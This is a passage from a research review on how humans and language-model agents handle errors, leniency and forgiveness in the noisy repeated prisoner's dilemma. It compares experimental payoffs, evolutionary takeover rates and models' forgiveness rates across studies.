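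Errors made people more lenient. With the 8-point benefit, leniency was 42% when the computer flipped no moves, 77% when it flipped one in sixteen and 66% when it flipped one in eight. Forgiveness followed the same pattern, at 19%, 47% and 32%. Many players wrote afterwards that they had assumed a partner's first defection was an error. They had good reason to, because the experimenters had told them how often errors would happen. Someone who misreads a colleague's note doesn't know how often such errors happen and may not consider the possibility of one.

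To infer which strategies people used, Fudenberg and colleagues drew up 20 candidates, partly from theory and partly from players' own descriptions. They assumed that each player followed one strategy through the last four matches, with occasional slips in choosing a move, and calculated which mix of strategies made the recorded choices most likely. When they tested the method on simulated players whose strategies they knew, it recovered roughly the right mix.

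Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, 60% to 63% of players used lenient rules. The common lenient rules were tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, and versions of Grim Trigger that wait for two or three consecutive rounds with a defection before defecting for good. Another 6% to 9% used tit-for-tat. Win-stay, lose-shift did not appear, even with the 8-point benefit, where it would have been an equilibrium.

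Most of the lenient players made choices that fit rules looking back over several rounds better than they fit the random forgiveness of generous tit-for-tat. Such leniency is predictable, so a partner could have exploited it by opening with a defection, but hardly anyone did. The best cooperative rule would have earned 5.3% less than the best rule that opens with a defection when the benefit was 4 points, but only 0.9% less at 5 points and 0.2% less at 8.

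Players knew when their own moves had flipped, so they could have responded with contrition, accepting the retaliation that followed. The estimates cannot show how many did, because none of the 20 candidate rules included contrition.

### When leniency and forgiveness pay

Fudenberg and colleagues also simulated how much each rule would earn against the estimated mix of players. The figures below are average points per match.

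| Rule | Lenient | Forgiving | 3 points | 4 points | 5 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | no | no | 3.73 | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |
| Grim Trigger | no | no | 3.02 | 8.40 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
| Grim Trigger after three bad rounds | yes | no | 1.79 | 9.02 | 14.67 | 29.23 |
| Tit-for-tat | no | yes | 2.40 | 8.71 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | yes | yes | 1.53 | 8.69 | 14.65 | 29.67 |
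| Win-stay, lose-shift | no | yes | 0.72 | 6.34 | 12.05 | 25.36 |

With the 3-point benefit, both qualities cost players money, because too many partners defect on purpose for it to be worth giving them the benefit of the doubt.

With the 4-point benefit, leniency raises earnings, but forgiveness adds nothing further. The patient version of Grim Trigger earns more than tit-for-two-tats, which also waits for a second defection but resumes cooperating once the partner does. A likely reason is that about one player in six always defected, and tit-for-two-tats starts cooperating with such a player again whenever an error turns one of that player's defections into cooperation.

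At higher benefits, strategies do badly mainly when they are neither lenient nor forgiving. Grim Trigger, which is neither, earns about 24 points with the 8-point benefit, and adding either leniency or forgiveness raises that to about 29. Having both adds less than a point more, because either one is usually enough to keep an accident from ending cooperation for good. However, unforgiving rules look better in these short matches than they would in longer ones. A player who gives up on a partner in round 6 of 8 loses little, but would lose much more by doing so early in a long relationship.

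### Seeing what the partner intended

If people are lenient because they can't tell accidents from betrayals, they should need less leniency when they can see their partner's intention. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, tested this with the same error rate of one in eight and the same chance of another round, but showed participants both the move their partner had chosen and the move that took effect. They compared new sessions of 128 people with sessions from the 2012 experiment, for a total of 338 participants.

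| | Intentions hidden | Intentions visible | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, 3-point benefit | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| Cooperation, 8-point benefit | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Leniency, 3-point benefit | 29% | 28% | 15% |
| Leniency, 8-point benefit | 66% | 55% | 42% |

When people could see their partners' intentions, they cooperated about as much as they did without errors. If a partner's intention and actual move differed, players' next move matched the intention 82% of the time. Players also used simpler strategies. With hidden intentions, 43% of the cooperative strategies relied on memory of the previous round at most. With visible intentions, the share was 74% when the benefit of cooperation was 3 points and 81% when it was 8 points. Rand and colleagues conclude that players in the earlier experiment used much of their longer memory to work out what partners had meant.

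Seeing intentions also made cooperation worthwhile, even though the payoffs and error rate stayed the same. With the 3-point benefit, constant defection scored highest when intentions were hidden. When players could see intentions, tit-for-tat based on the partner's intended move scored 5.5 points a match, compared with 4.1 for constant defection.

Some players took the outcome into account. With the 3-point benefit, about 15% of players used a punitive rule that treated accidental defections as intentional, but punished only after two bad rounds in a row. With the 8-point benefit, about 19% used a tolerant rule that retaliated only when the partner had intended to defect and succeeded. Players showed no sign of learning to disregard outcomes as they gained experience.

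A small follow-up experiment suggests that wording alone can change how deliberate an error looks. Rand and colleagues asked 96 people online to judge a case in which a player chose to cooperate but ended up defecting. Some read that the computer had changed the move by error, and others read about a lottery between two outcomes. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group rated the defection 2.27 for intentionality and the second 3.33. However, the participants were reading instructions from an experimenter, not a message from a partner with something to gain.

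### Claims of good intentions

Outside the laboratory, people often have only a partner's word for what it intended, and the partner may be lying. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, studied this with 312 participants in Nottingham. The error rate was again one in eight, and a player who cooperated gave up 2 points so that the partner gained 3 or 4. In half of the sessions, players sent one of two messages with each move, in effect "I chose to cooperate" or "I chose to defect". The messages always arrived intact, but players could lie in them.

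With the 4-point benefit, messages raised intended cooperation from 33% to 44% of moves. With the 3-point benefit, intended cooperation fell from 25% to 21%, a difference that could easily be chance. The fall was larger in the first round of a match, from 39% to 28%, but still only marginally significant. The evidence that messages help when cooperation is already worthwhile is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do harm when it isn't.

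Most messages were honest (78% with the 4-point benefit and 68% with the 3-point benefit), but claims of good intentions after a defection were usually false. Only 24% of those claims with the 4-point benefit, and 8% with the 3-point benefit, came from players who had chosen to cooperate but whose move was changed by an error.

The figures are low because accidents were rare compared with lies. In the 3-point sessions, players honestly cooperated in 20% of moves, and the computer turned an eighth of those into defections, or 2.5% of all moves. Players defected on purpose while claiming to cooperate in about 32% of moves, and seven-eighths of those took effect, or about 28% of all moves. Among defections that came with a claim of cooperation, false claims outnumbered true ones by about eleven to one.

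People checked the claim against the partner's record. In the 4-point sessions, when a partner defected but claimed to have cooperated, players cooperated next 52% of the time if the partner had cooperated and said so in the previous round. They cooperated 16% of the time if the partner had also defected and made the same excuse in that round. When a partner openly admitted defecting after a cooperative round, players cooperated 29% of the time, so the excuse seemed to help a partner with a good record. However, these situations arose during play, and partners who made excuses may have differed in other ways from those who admitted defecting.

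Players followed a partner's stated intention much less often than one they could see. With the 3-point benefit, players who could see the partner's intention followed it in 84% of cases where it differed from the outcome. When they had only the partner's message, their next move matched the message 29% of the time and otherwise matched the partner's actual move. The participants came from different universities, which may explain part of the gap. Nottingham players cooperated less in general. Without messages, they intended to cooperate in 33% of moves in the 4-point game, compared with 49% at Harvard. Arechar and colleagues attribute this to the participants or the sequence of match lengths, because Camerer and co-authors had replicated the Harvard results almost exactly with Caltech participants in 2016.

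Players also used messages to mark retaliation. They admitted to about 45% to 49% of their first deliberate defections in a match, but admitted to later ones more often, especially after a partner had openly defected. Arechar and colleagues suggest that players may have wanted the partner to recognise the defection as punishment, or may have disliked lying. Either way, when a player admits to a deliberate defection, the partner need not wonder whether it was an accident.

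Players could not use the messages to apologize for errors. They sent each message with their move, before they knew whether the computer would flip the move, and could not add an explanation afterwards. They could choose from only two fixed sentences, so the receiver always knew what a message meant and only had to decide whether it was true.

### Errors that only one player can see

*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) comes closest to studying misreading. Each player received a signal of the partner's move, which was wrong 10% of the time, and each match had a 90% chance of continuing after every round. In the public version, both players saw both signals, so a player knew when its cooperation had appeared as defection. In the private version, each player saw only the signal about its partner. This makes the error a perception error,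 because a cooperator could not know that it had looked like a defector. Players could not work this out from their payoffs either, which depended only on their own move and the signal they received. A third group of players saw every move correctly.

People cooperated about as often with private errors as with public ones or none, although the two players' moves matched slightly less often. This much cooperation is surprising because, in theory, cooperating under private errors requires very intricate strategies. The most common cooperative strategies were lenient in both versions with errors, but none were lenient when players saw every move correctly.

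Leniency makes particular sense when errors are private. If B has good reason to expect A to cooperate, a bad signal is probably false, and B can avoid starting a cycle of retaliation by ignoring it.

In their 2015 working paper, Aoyagi and colleagues reported that strategies were less forgiving with private errors than with public ones. This is plausible because players with private signals may disagree about when a punishment started and when it should stop. The abstract of the published article repeats only the finding about leniency, so the finding about forgiveness is less certain.

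Players also seem to take the reliability of signals into account. In an experiment by Matsushima and Toyama (2013), which Aoyagi and colleagues review, players distinguished more sharply between good and bad signals when the signals were more accurate.

All of these experiments used small stakes. Harvard players in the 2012 study earned about $22 for a 90-minute session, including a $10 show-up fee, and they never learned who their partners were. It is uncertain whether people would be as patient with a suspected betrayal that could make them lose a job or a contract.

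The computer also drew each error independently, the condition under which waiting for a second defection before retaliating works best. At a 10% error rate, a cooperative partner looks like a defector in both of two given consecutive rounds 1% of the time. But if B misreads the same phrase whenever A uses it, waiting for a second message only delays B's retaliation by one round.

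## Strategies written by language models and tested under noise

The people in these experiments chose one move at a time. A language model can instead write out its whole strategy in advance, and a developer can test that strategy over thousands of rounds before anyone relies on it. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, did this with ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, partly because earlier research had found that models choosing single moves miss simple patterns, such as an opponent copying them. (Models did choose every move in the tournaments that Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) describe in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*.)

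### From words to code

Willis and colleagues asked each model for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, 25 of each for every prompt style. The Default prompt explained the game and requested a strategy in words. With the Refine prompt, the model then listed criticisms of its strategy and rewrote it. The Prose prompt described a real-world situation with the same incentives, such as a negotiation over trade protocols, without using the language of game theory. The model wrote a strategy for that situation, then adapted it to the game.

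ChatGPT-4o turned all the strategies into Python programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds with Axelrod's payoffs. In the noisy matches, each move had an independent 10% chance of flipping.

These flips are implementation errors. The language model writes the programs before the match begins, and they choose their moves from a record of past cooperation and defection. No agent interprets a message, so the results show how well models plan for accidents, not how they read ambiguous language.

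### Cooperative strategies against each other

The cooperative and neutral strategies mostly began by cooperating and then roughly followed tit-for-tat. The next table shows the average payoff per round when cooperative strategies from the same model and prompt style played each other. For comparison, it also lists calculated long-run payoffs for pairs using the rules from earlier sections.

| Pair | No noise | 10% of moves flipped |
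|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Default | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Refine | 2.86 | 2.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Prose | 2.64 | 2.51 |
| ChatGPT-4o, Default | 3.00 | 2.62 |
| ChatGPT-4o, Refine | 2.99 | 2.61 |
| ChatGPT-4o, Prose | 2.82 | 2.74 |
| Unconditional cooperators | 3.00 | 2.89 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 3.00 | 2.81 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving one third | 3.00 | 2.74 |
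| Win-stay, lose-shift | 3.00 | 2.60 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3.00 | 2.25 |

Two unconditional cooperators lose 0.11 points to the flips alone, because 19% of rounds contain at least one accidental defection. Any further loss comes from how the players respond. ChatGPT-4o's strategies did clearly better than tit-for-tat under all three prompts, so they must have had some way of ending cycles of retaliation. With the Prose prompt they earned as much as generous tit-for-tat, but they may have used a different rule.

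Claude's Default and Refine strategies earned less than tit-for-tat. They were labelled cooperative and did cooperate without noise, but they recovered badly from accidents. Willis and colleagues infer that about half of all rounds ended in mutual defection. That estimate is slightly too high because, with each move flipped 10% of the time, the two players' moves must differ in at least 18% of rounds on average. At these payoffs, that limits mutual defection to 43% of rounds.

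*Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation* (Willis, Du and Leibo, 2025), the conference version of the study, covers only ChatGPT-4o and has no noisy matches. The findings about Claude and about noise therefore come only from the longer preprint.

### Why a real-world framing may have helped Claude

Claude's cooperative strategies lost 0.13 points to noise with the Prose prompt and 0.92 with the Default prompt. Willis and colleagues suggest that Claude understood better that an opponent's aggressive act might be an accident when it was thinking about a real situation. Negotiators know that delegations make mistakes, which the textbook prisoner's dilemma leaves out.

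However, Claude's Prose strategies were less cooperative to begin with. Without noise, they earned 2.64 points against each other, so they were already defecting in a fair number of rounds and had less cooperation to lose. The three attitudes also became harder to tell apart. In noisy games, even Claude's aggressive Prose strategies earned 2.19 against each other, more than its cooperative strategies earned under the other two prompts. Willis and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that Claude had trouble understanding intentions in this setting, which fits poorly with their suggestion that the framing improved its understanding.

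Another possible cause is that Claude's programs often compared their running score with the opponent's before choosing a move, a habit Willis and colleagues did not notice in ChatGPT-4o's. This makes sense without noise, since an opponent can only get ahead by defecting. When 10% of moves are flipped, however, the scores of two players who never intend to defect drift apart by chance, typically by about 20 points after 100 rounds. A program that defects whenever it falls too far behind would respond to this drift as if it were exploitation. If the Prose prompt led Claude to compare scores less often, that alone could explain much of the improvement, but Willis and colleagues do not report how common the habit was under each prompt style.

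Both models still recognised the game under the Prose prompt and produced strategies that drew on game theory. The prompt also changed the procedure by making the model think through a situation before it saw the game's rules. An experiment that kept the two steps but removed the real-world setting could show whether the setting mattered.

### Selection in a population of twelve

Willis and colleagues used a Moran process, a standard model of selection in a fixed-size population, to find out which attitudes would spread if successful agents replaced unsuccessful ones. Each of twelve players has an attitude and plays all the others, drawing a random strategy of that attitude for every match. The simulation then copies one player, chosen with probability proportional to its total payoff, and the copy replaces a player chosen at random. These steps repeat until all twelve players have the same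 attitude.

If payoffs made no difference, each attitude's chance of taking over the population would equal its starting share. Aggression would take over a third of the time in a balanced population, with four players of each attitude, and two thirds of the time in a population that starts with eight aggressive players.

Even a modest payoff advantage adds up over many replacements. In a balanced population of Claude's Default strategies without noise, an aggressive player averages 1.47 points a round and the others about 2.4. The first player copied is therefore aggressive 23% of the time instead of 33%, and aggressive players took over in only 4% of runs. With noise, the first player copied is aggressive 29% of the time, and aggressive players took over in 15% of runs.

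Under noise, aggressive takeovers became more common in balanced populations for both models and all three prompts. The largest increase was with Claude's Refine strategies, from 16% to 37%, and the smallest was with ChatGPT-4o's Default strategies, from 14% to 16%. Willis and colleagues ran each condition only 100 times, so an increase of a few points could be due to chance. When eight of the twelve players started out aggressive, noise increased aggressive takeovers in five of six cases. The exception was ChatGPT-4o's Default strategies, for which takeovers fell from 66% to 59%.

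### Newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (May 2026) applied the same protocol to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 500 runs per condition. Each provider's model wrote both the strategies and the code. In *Not a Monolith* (August 2026), Zúñiga Bolívar tested four Chinese models and had GPT-5.4 Mini convert all their strategies into code, so that differences in coding ability could not be mistaken for differences in strategy.

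The table covers balanced populations. The first three columns of figures give the share of runs in which aggression took over, without and with noise. The last three give the percentage-point fall in cooperative takeovers.

| Model | Aggressive, Default | Aggressive, Refine | Aggressive, Prose | Cooperative fall, Default | Cooperative fall, Refine | Cooperative fall, Prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
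| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 24% | 23% → 29% | 5% → 28% | 9 | −1 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% → 20% | 21% → 36% | 24% → 40% | 10 | 14 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% → 31% | 27% → 32% | 19% → 36% | 6 | 3 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% → 14% | 4% → 25% | 12% → 31% | 7 | 28 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9% → 42% | 16% → 38% | 13% → 40% | 18 | 8 | 18 |
| Qwen3-Max | 1% → 44% | 12% → 29% | 14% → 31% | 18 | 8 | 11 |
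| Kimi K2.5 | 2% → 28% | 13% → 25% | 18% → 31% | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8% → 35% | 23% → 35% | 21% → 41% | 14 | 13 | 7 |

Noise increased aggressive takeovers in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, both in the May study and in August. The increase could be large in populations that started with eight aggressive players. With Claude Sonnet 4.6's Default strategies, aggressive players took over in 12% of these runs without noise and in 60% with it.

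Zúñiga Bolívar had predicted that newer models would cope better with noise. On average, cooperative takeovers fell by about 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He calls this suggestive but unconfirmed, because the Claude 3.5 Sonnet figure comes from 100 runs and a gap that large could easily be chance (*p* ≈ 0.4).

The case for improvement is weaker than that, because neutral strategies behave almost the same as cooperative ones, and the fall in cooperative takeovers doesn't change when aggressive strategies replace neutral ones. Judged by aggressive takeovers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 does worse than its predecessor, with an average rise of 17 points against 12, though this difference could also be chance. ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Mini show a wider gap in the same direction, with rises of 7 and 17 points.

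More runs would not settle the question, because all 500 runs for a combination use a single set of strategies, and another set from the same model might perform better or worse under noise. Both of Zúñiga Bolívar's studies also used separate "noise-aware" strategies for the noisy games, so the increases in the table combine the effect of accidents with the effect of any changes the models made to their strategies because they expected accidents. Willis and colleagues do not say whether they did the same.

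Zúñiga Bolívar describes the Chinese models as "somewhat more noise-sensitive" than the others, but his own measure fell by an average of 12 points for the Chinese models and 11 for the others. Aggressive takeovers differed more, rising by 22 points for the Chinese models and 16 for the others. But the two groups used different code converters, and he checked the converter's influence only in games without noise.

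### Retaliation or hidden aggression

Noise could favour aggression in two ways. Accidental defections may set off retaliation between cooperative strategies, which lowers their payoffs and removes their advantage. Alternatively, Willis and colleagues suggest that accidents may disguise deliberate aggression. Without noise, a partner that breaks a run of mutual cooperation is surely trying to exploit the other player. With noise, the partner may have defected by accident, so there is less reason to punish it, and a restrained aggressor can benefit from the doubt.

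Such an aggressor could stay hidden for many rounds. Suppose a player cooperates but deliberately defects in one round out of ten. With 10% flips, its partner sees defections in 18% of rounds, compared with 10% for an honest player. The partner would need about 150 rounds to detect this difference 90% of the time while wrongly accusing an honest player 5% of the time. A match of 1,000 rounds is long enough, but only if the partner's program counts defections.

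Willis and colleagues' published payoffs allow a partial test. If retaliation is responsible, the cooperative strategies should lose points while the aggressive ones gain little. If aggressive strategies' defections are being mistaken for flips, their lead over cooperative opponents should grow. The table gives average payoffs in a balanced population, calculated from the head-to-head results, and the aggressive player's lead in matches against cooperative opponents.

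| Strategies | Aggressive payoff | Cooperative payoff | Aggressive lead over a cooperative opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Default | 1.47 → 1.51 | 2.41 → 1.87 | 0.01 → −0.08 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Refine | 2.04 → 2.03 | 2.51 → 2.06 | 0.08 → 0.04 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Prose | 2.06 → 2.33 | 2.42 → 2.38 | 0.22 → 0.23 |
| ChatGPT-4o, Default | 2.08 → 1.99 | 2.47 → 2.26 | 0.54 → 0.48 |
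| ChatGPT-4o, Refine | 2.49 → 2.39 | 2.82 → 2.52 | 0.04 → 0.10 |
| ChatGPT-4o, Prose | 2.14 → 2.34 | 2.58 → 2.48 | 0.21 → 0.44 |

Claude's Default and Refine strategies fit the retaliation explanation closely. Noise barely changed the aggressive players' payoffs but lowered the cooperative players' payoffs by about half a point, and the aggressive players did not gain an advantage over cooperative opponents. One of these two cases had the largest rise in aggressive takeovers in the study. ChatGPT-4o's Default and Refine strategies show a milder version of this pattern, in which all players lost points but cooperative players lost more.

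Hidden aggression fits ChatGPT-4o's Prose strategies better. Its aggressive players gained 0.2 points, and their lead over cooperative opponents doubled. Each lone defection puts the defector 5 points ahead, so the doubled lead means the gap between the two sides' defection rates grew from about 4% of rounds to 9%. Claude's aggressive Prose strategies also gained points, but their lead stayed the same. They did better mainly because they fought less among themselves.

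A simple calculation shows how much ordinary echoes could contribute to the newer models' results. In a group of four players who always intend to defect and eight who use tit-for-tat, defection takes over about 1% of the time without noise and 17% of the time when noise flips 10% of moves. If the tit-for-tat players could avoid echoes with each other, the 17% would fall to 7%. The defectors in this example are openly aggressive, so a rise of this size doesn't require hidden aggression.

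GPT-5.4 Mini's Default strategies, which rose from 2% to 14%, are within this range. Qwen3-Max's rose from 1% to 44%. Its aggressive strategies never cooperated in the games without noise, and the calculation reproduces the 1% almost exactly, but it gives a figure far below 44% for the noisy games. A share above one third means that the aggressive strategies did better than the others, either by exploiting them or by defecting less against each other. The takeover figures alone are not enough to determine which, and the aggressive strategies written for the noisy games may not have been constant defectors.

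Researchers could tell these explanations apart by recording both the intended and the actual moves in each round. To identify retaliation, they could replay a match with the same random numbers but with one flip removed. Any defections that disappear from the following rounds are retaliation caused by that flip. Hidden aggression would appear as intended defections that follow several rounds of mutual cooperation, with no flip to provoke them. If partners punish these defections less often in noisy games than in noiseless ones, the noise is protecting the aggressor. Running each set of strategies with and without noise would also show how much of the change comes from the flips and how much from what the models wrote.

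Neither research team reports these counts, but both released their code and strategies, so the tests would take little effort to run. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test for group games in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They recorded how often each coded strategy cooperated after every possible sequence of opponents' moves in a seven-round game with four players, which gave 5,461 histories. Seven rounds of the two-player game would need only 127. To detect contrition, the test would also have to flip some of the strategy's own past moves, since a contrite player responds differently to a defection that it provoked.

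## How language models respond to a single defection

Unless a language model writes its strategy as code that a developer can check, researchers have to infer from its moves how it responds to a defection. In the usual experiment, the model reads the payoffs and past moves as text and replies with a single move, without exchanging messages with its partner. How long a retaliation cycle lasts depends mainly on how often the model cooperates after seeing a defection.

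Almost all the evidence concerns deliberate defections by the partner. The experiments rarely include the random errors used in the theoretical models, and they never include misreadings, because the prompt gives the partner's moves correctly.

### GPT-4 and a partner that defects once

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, paired GPT-4 with a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. They told GPT-4 in the prompt that the game would last ten rounds. Each player scored 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected, while a lone defector scored 10 and its partner nothing. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in every round after that.

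After its partner defected once, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game, as a Grim Trigger player would. In the journal version, *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), this earned it 90 points because the partner never retaliated. It would have earned 72 if it had cooperated from round 2 onwards. However, GPT-4 did not exploit every partner that allowed it. It cooperated in all ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator and earned 80 points, when constant defection would have earned 100.

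Akata and colleagues varied the prompt to test whether its wording explained the result. They reordered and relabelled the options, replaced points with dollars or coins, added cover stories and lengthened the game. When they combined different labels with different units of payment, the two players cooperated together in at most 10% of rounds, except in two combinations that used coins. When the prompt announced that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, so it was able to use the partner's pattern but did so to score more points.

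When the prompt said that the other player could sometimes make mistakes, GPT-4 still retaliated in round 2 but, according to the preprint, began cooperating again in round 3, only after its partner had done so. Tit-for-tat would have made the same moves. The sentence about mistakes thus turned a permanent punishment into a single retaliation. This was enough to restore cooperation with a program that ignored retaliation, but with a tit-for-tat partner, it would have started a cycle of alternating defections.

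The idea for this test came from the Harvard experiments by Fudenberg and colleagues, where most players let a first defection pass when cooperation was worthwhile. GPT-4 did not show this leniency, even when the prompt warned it about mistakes. The Harvard players knew about errors and also experienced them, whereas GPT-4 only received the warning, and the program defected as planned. The test therefore comes closer to isolating the effect of expecting errors.

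However, this was a small test of an old model. In the preprint, Akata and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, to zero, so the result is closer to a single game than to an average over many. The prompt also gave no error rate. A warning that one move in eight goes wrong might have a different effect from a warning that one in a thousand does.

### Cooperation after each joint outcome

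A player can respond to its own last move as well as its partner's. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* therefore measures how often each model cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The table shows the rates for the rules from earlier sections, assuming players carry them out without error.

| Rule | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the player defected | Both defected |
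|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving one third | 100% | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 100% | depends on standing | 100% | depends on standing |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Grim Trigger | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments with Axelrod's payoffs. Each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after any given round, depending on the tournament. The models received this probability and up to 20 past moves, and had to explain each choice before making it. In the last tournament, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash played each other, a random player and a program that tried to infer its partner's strategy.

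Claude 3 Haiku was the most likely to cooperate after a partner had exploited it. GPT-4o mini was somewhat less likely to do so, and Gemini 2.5 Flash retaliated more and took more opportunities to exploit others. All three still cooperated in at least 92% of their moves, so they had few chances to retaliate against each other.

Claude 3 Haiku also often returned to cooperation after a successful defection, which fits all three versions of tit-for-tat but not Grim Trigger or win-stay, lose-shift. A contrite player accepts retaliation for its own unprovoked defections but still punishes other players' unprovoked defections. The four rates combine these situations, so they can't be used to identify contrition.

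Payne and Alloui-Cros describe the random player as a source of noise, and they reintroduced it in every phase of one tournament. This noise differs from a flipped move because the random player defects half the time whatever its partner does, so forgiving it does not restore cooperation. A model would be right to learn to retaliate against it, but the same habit would be harmful with a cooperative partner whose moves sometimes went wrong.

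Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, used a larger field of 240 classical strategies. Games lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round, and each pair played 20 times. Singh et al. describe the models as generous but report no forgiveness rate in the main text.

They also changed some partners' strategies mid-game. When a cooperative partner became a defector, the models' cooperation fell by about 20% and then slowly recovered. This tests adaptation to a lasting change, which calls for less forgiveness than an isolated error does.

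The comparison with ten human players is weak evidence because its results are inconsistent. Singh and colleagues report that the best model adapted to a switch in 3.7 rounds and people in 5.4, but they write in their introduction that the models were slower. The payoffs also look too high. Against partners with a fixed strategy, models reportedly cooperated in 81% of moves and earned 4.25 points. If 4.25 is an average per round, it is impossible with the stated rewards, which allow at most about 3.4.

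### From a forgiveness rate to the length of a quarrel

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, reports the figures needed to estimate how long a retaliation cycle would last. He tested 25 models from seven developers on ten cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The prompt included the number of rounds, usually ten, and the full history of play. Nine models, most of them the larger ones, played only against scripted strategies, once in each combination. The other 16 also played each other and copies of themselves, with five matches per combination.

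The table gives the results for ten of the models. The last column shows how many defections each rate is based on.

| Model | Cooperation after the partner cooperated | Cooperation after the partner defected | Defections seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.7% | 8.8% | 227 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 1,875 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 181 |
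| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 195 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | 1,726 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | 248 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.0% | 11.1% | 3,206 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7% | 22.8% | 1,208 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 1,957 |

Each of the 25 models cooperated after at most about a quarter of the defections it saw. A high rate in this column does not always indicate forgiveness. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, cooperated more often after a defection than after cooperation, so it would be a poor partner even without misunderstandings.

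Take Claude Opus 4.6, whose forgiveness rate *g* is 4.5%. Suppose two copies are cooperating and one misreads the other's move. If they otherwise return every cooperative move, the expected number of retaliations before one of them forgives is

(1 − *g*)/*g* = 0.955/0.045 ≈ 21.

If the misreading happens in round 3 of a ten-round match, the agents have seven more rounds in which one of them could forgive. At a forgiveness rate of 4.5%, the probability that neither does is 0.955⁷, or about 72%. Affonso writes that forgiveness rates of 4% to 9% prevent a single defection from locking players into mutual defection permanently. That may hold in a long relationship, but at 4.5% most retaliation cycles would continue to the end of this match. The expected number of retaliations is between four and five at GPT-4o Mini's forgiveness rate and more than 300 at Gemini 3 Flash's.

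The estimate is rough even for Claude Opus 4.6, whose 4.5% comes from 8 cooperative moves after 179 defections. Treating those responses as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.3% to 8.6%. At the low end, we would expect 43 retaliations before a cooperative move, and at the high end, 11.

The forgiveness rate also combines results from every kind of partner. Constant defectors, which a sensible player wouldn't forgive, would account for 36 of the 179 defections if the model met one in each version of the prisoner's dilemma. Leaving them out would raise the rate to at most 5.6%, so they are not the main reason it is low. But many of the remaining defections probably came during a run of mutual defections, and a model may treat those differently from a single defection after long cooperation.

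The assumption that the two copies always return cooperation matters more. If they do, and each misreads 1% of moves, the formula from the theory section predicts that they will see cooperation 84% of the time in the long run. But Claude Opus 4.6 defected after 7.2% of its partners' cooperative moves. If it did so with a copy of itself, the predicted figure would fall to 40%, because these defections would start retaliation much more often than misreadings would.

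The timing of those defections determines which prediction is closer. Affonso found that the larger Claude models cooperated in every round of the standard prisoner's dilemma with an unconditional cooperator, so the 7.2% seems to come from other games or from matches with less reliable partners. Some of it could be lingering distrust, where the model keeps defecting after its partner has gone back to cooperating. This would make an echo more likely to turn into mutual defection.

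The second round comes closer to testing the response to a single defection, because the models have then seen only one move by their partner. Four Claude models (Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6) cooperated in the first round of every match but in only 67% to 71% of second rounds, a drop of 29 to 33 percentage points. In the prisoner's dilemmas, three of the 13 scripted partners always open with a defection and another, which plays at random, does so half the time, so partners defect first in about 27% of matches. The drop is roughly what we would expect if the models retaliated against nearly every opening defection, though the comparison is approximate because the other games used different scripts. The models also had no reason to think that an opening defection was a mistake.

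A known final round also lowers the forgiveness rates. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds and never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. An agent in a game with no fixed end might forgive more.

A newer model can cooperate more than its predecessor but forgive less. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in 57% of moves overall, twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its forgiveness rate was 0.3%, compared with 11.1% for the older model. A developer who checked only overall cooperation would think the newer model was a safer partner, although a single error could do more damage with it. Among OpenAI's small models, both measures fell. The forgiveness rate was 18.3% for GPT-4o Mini, 5.6% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 2.8% for GPT-5 Mini.

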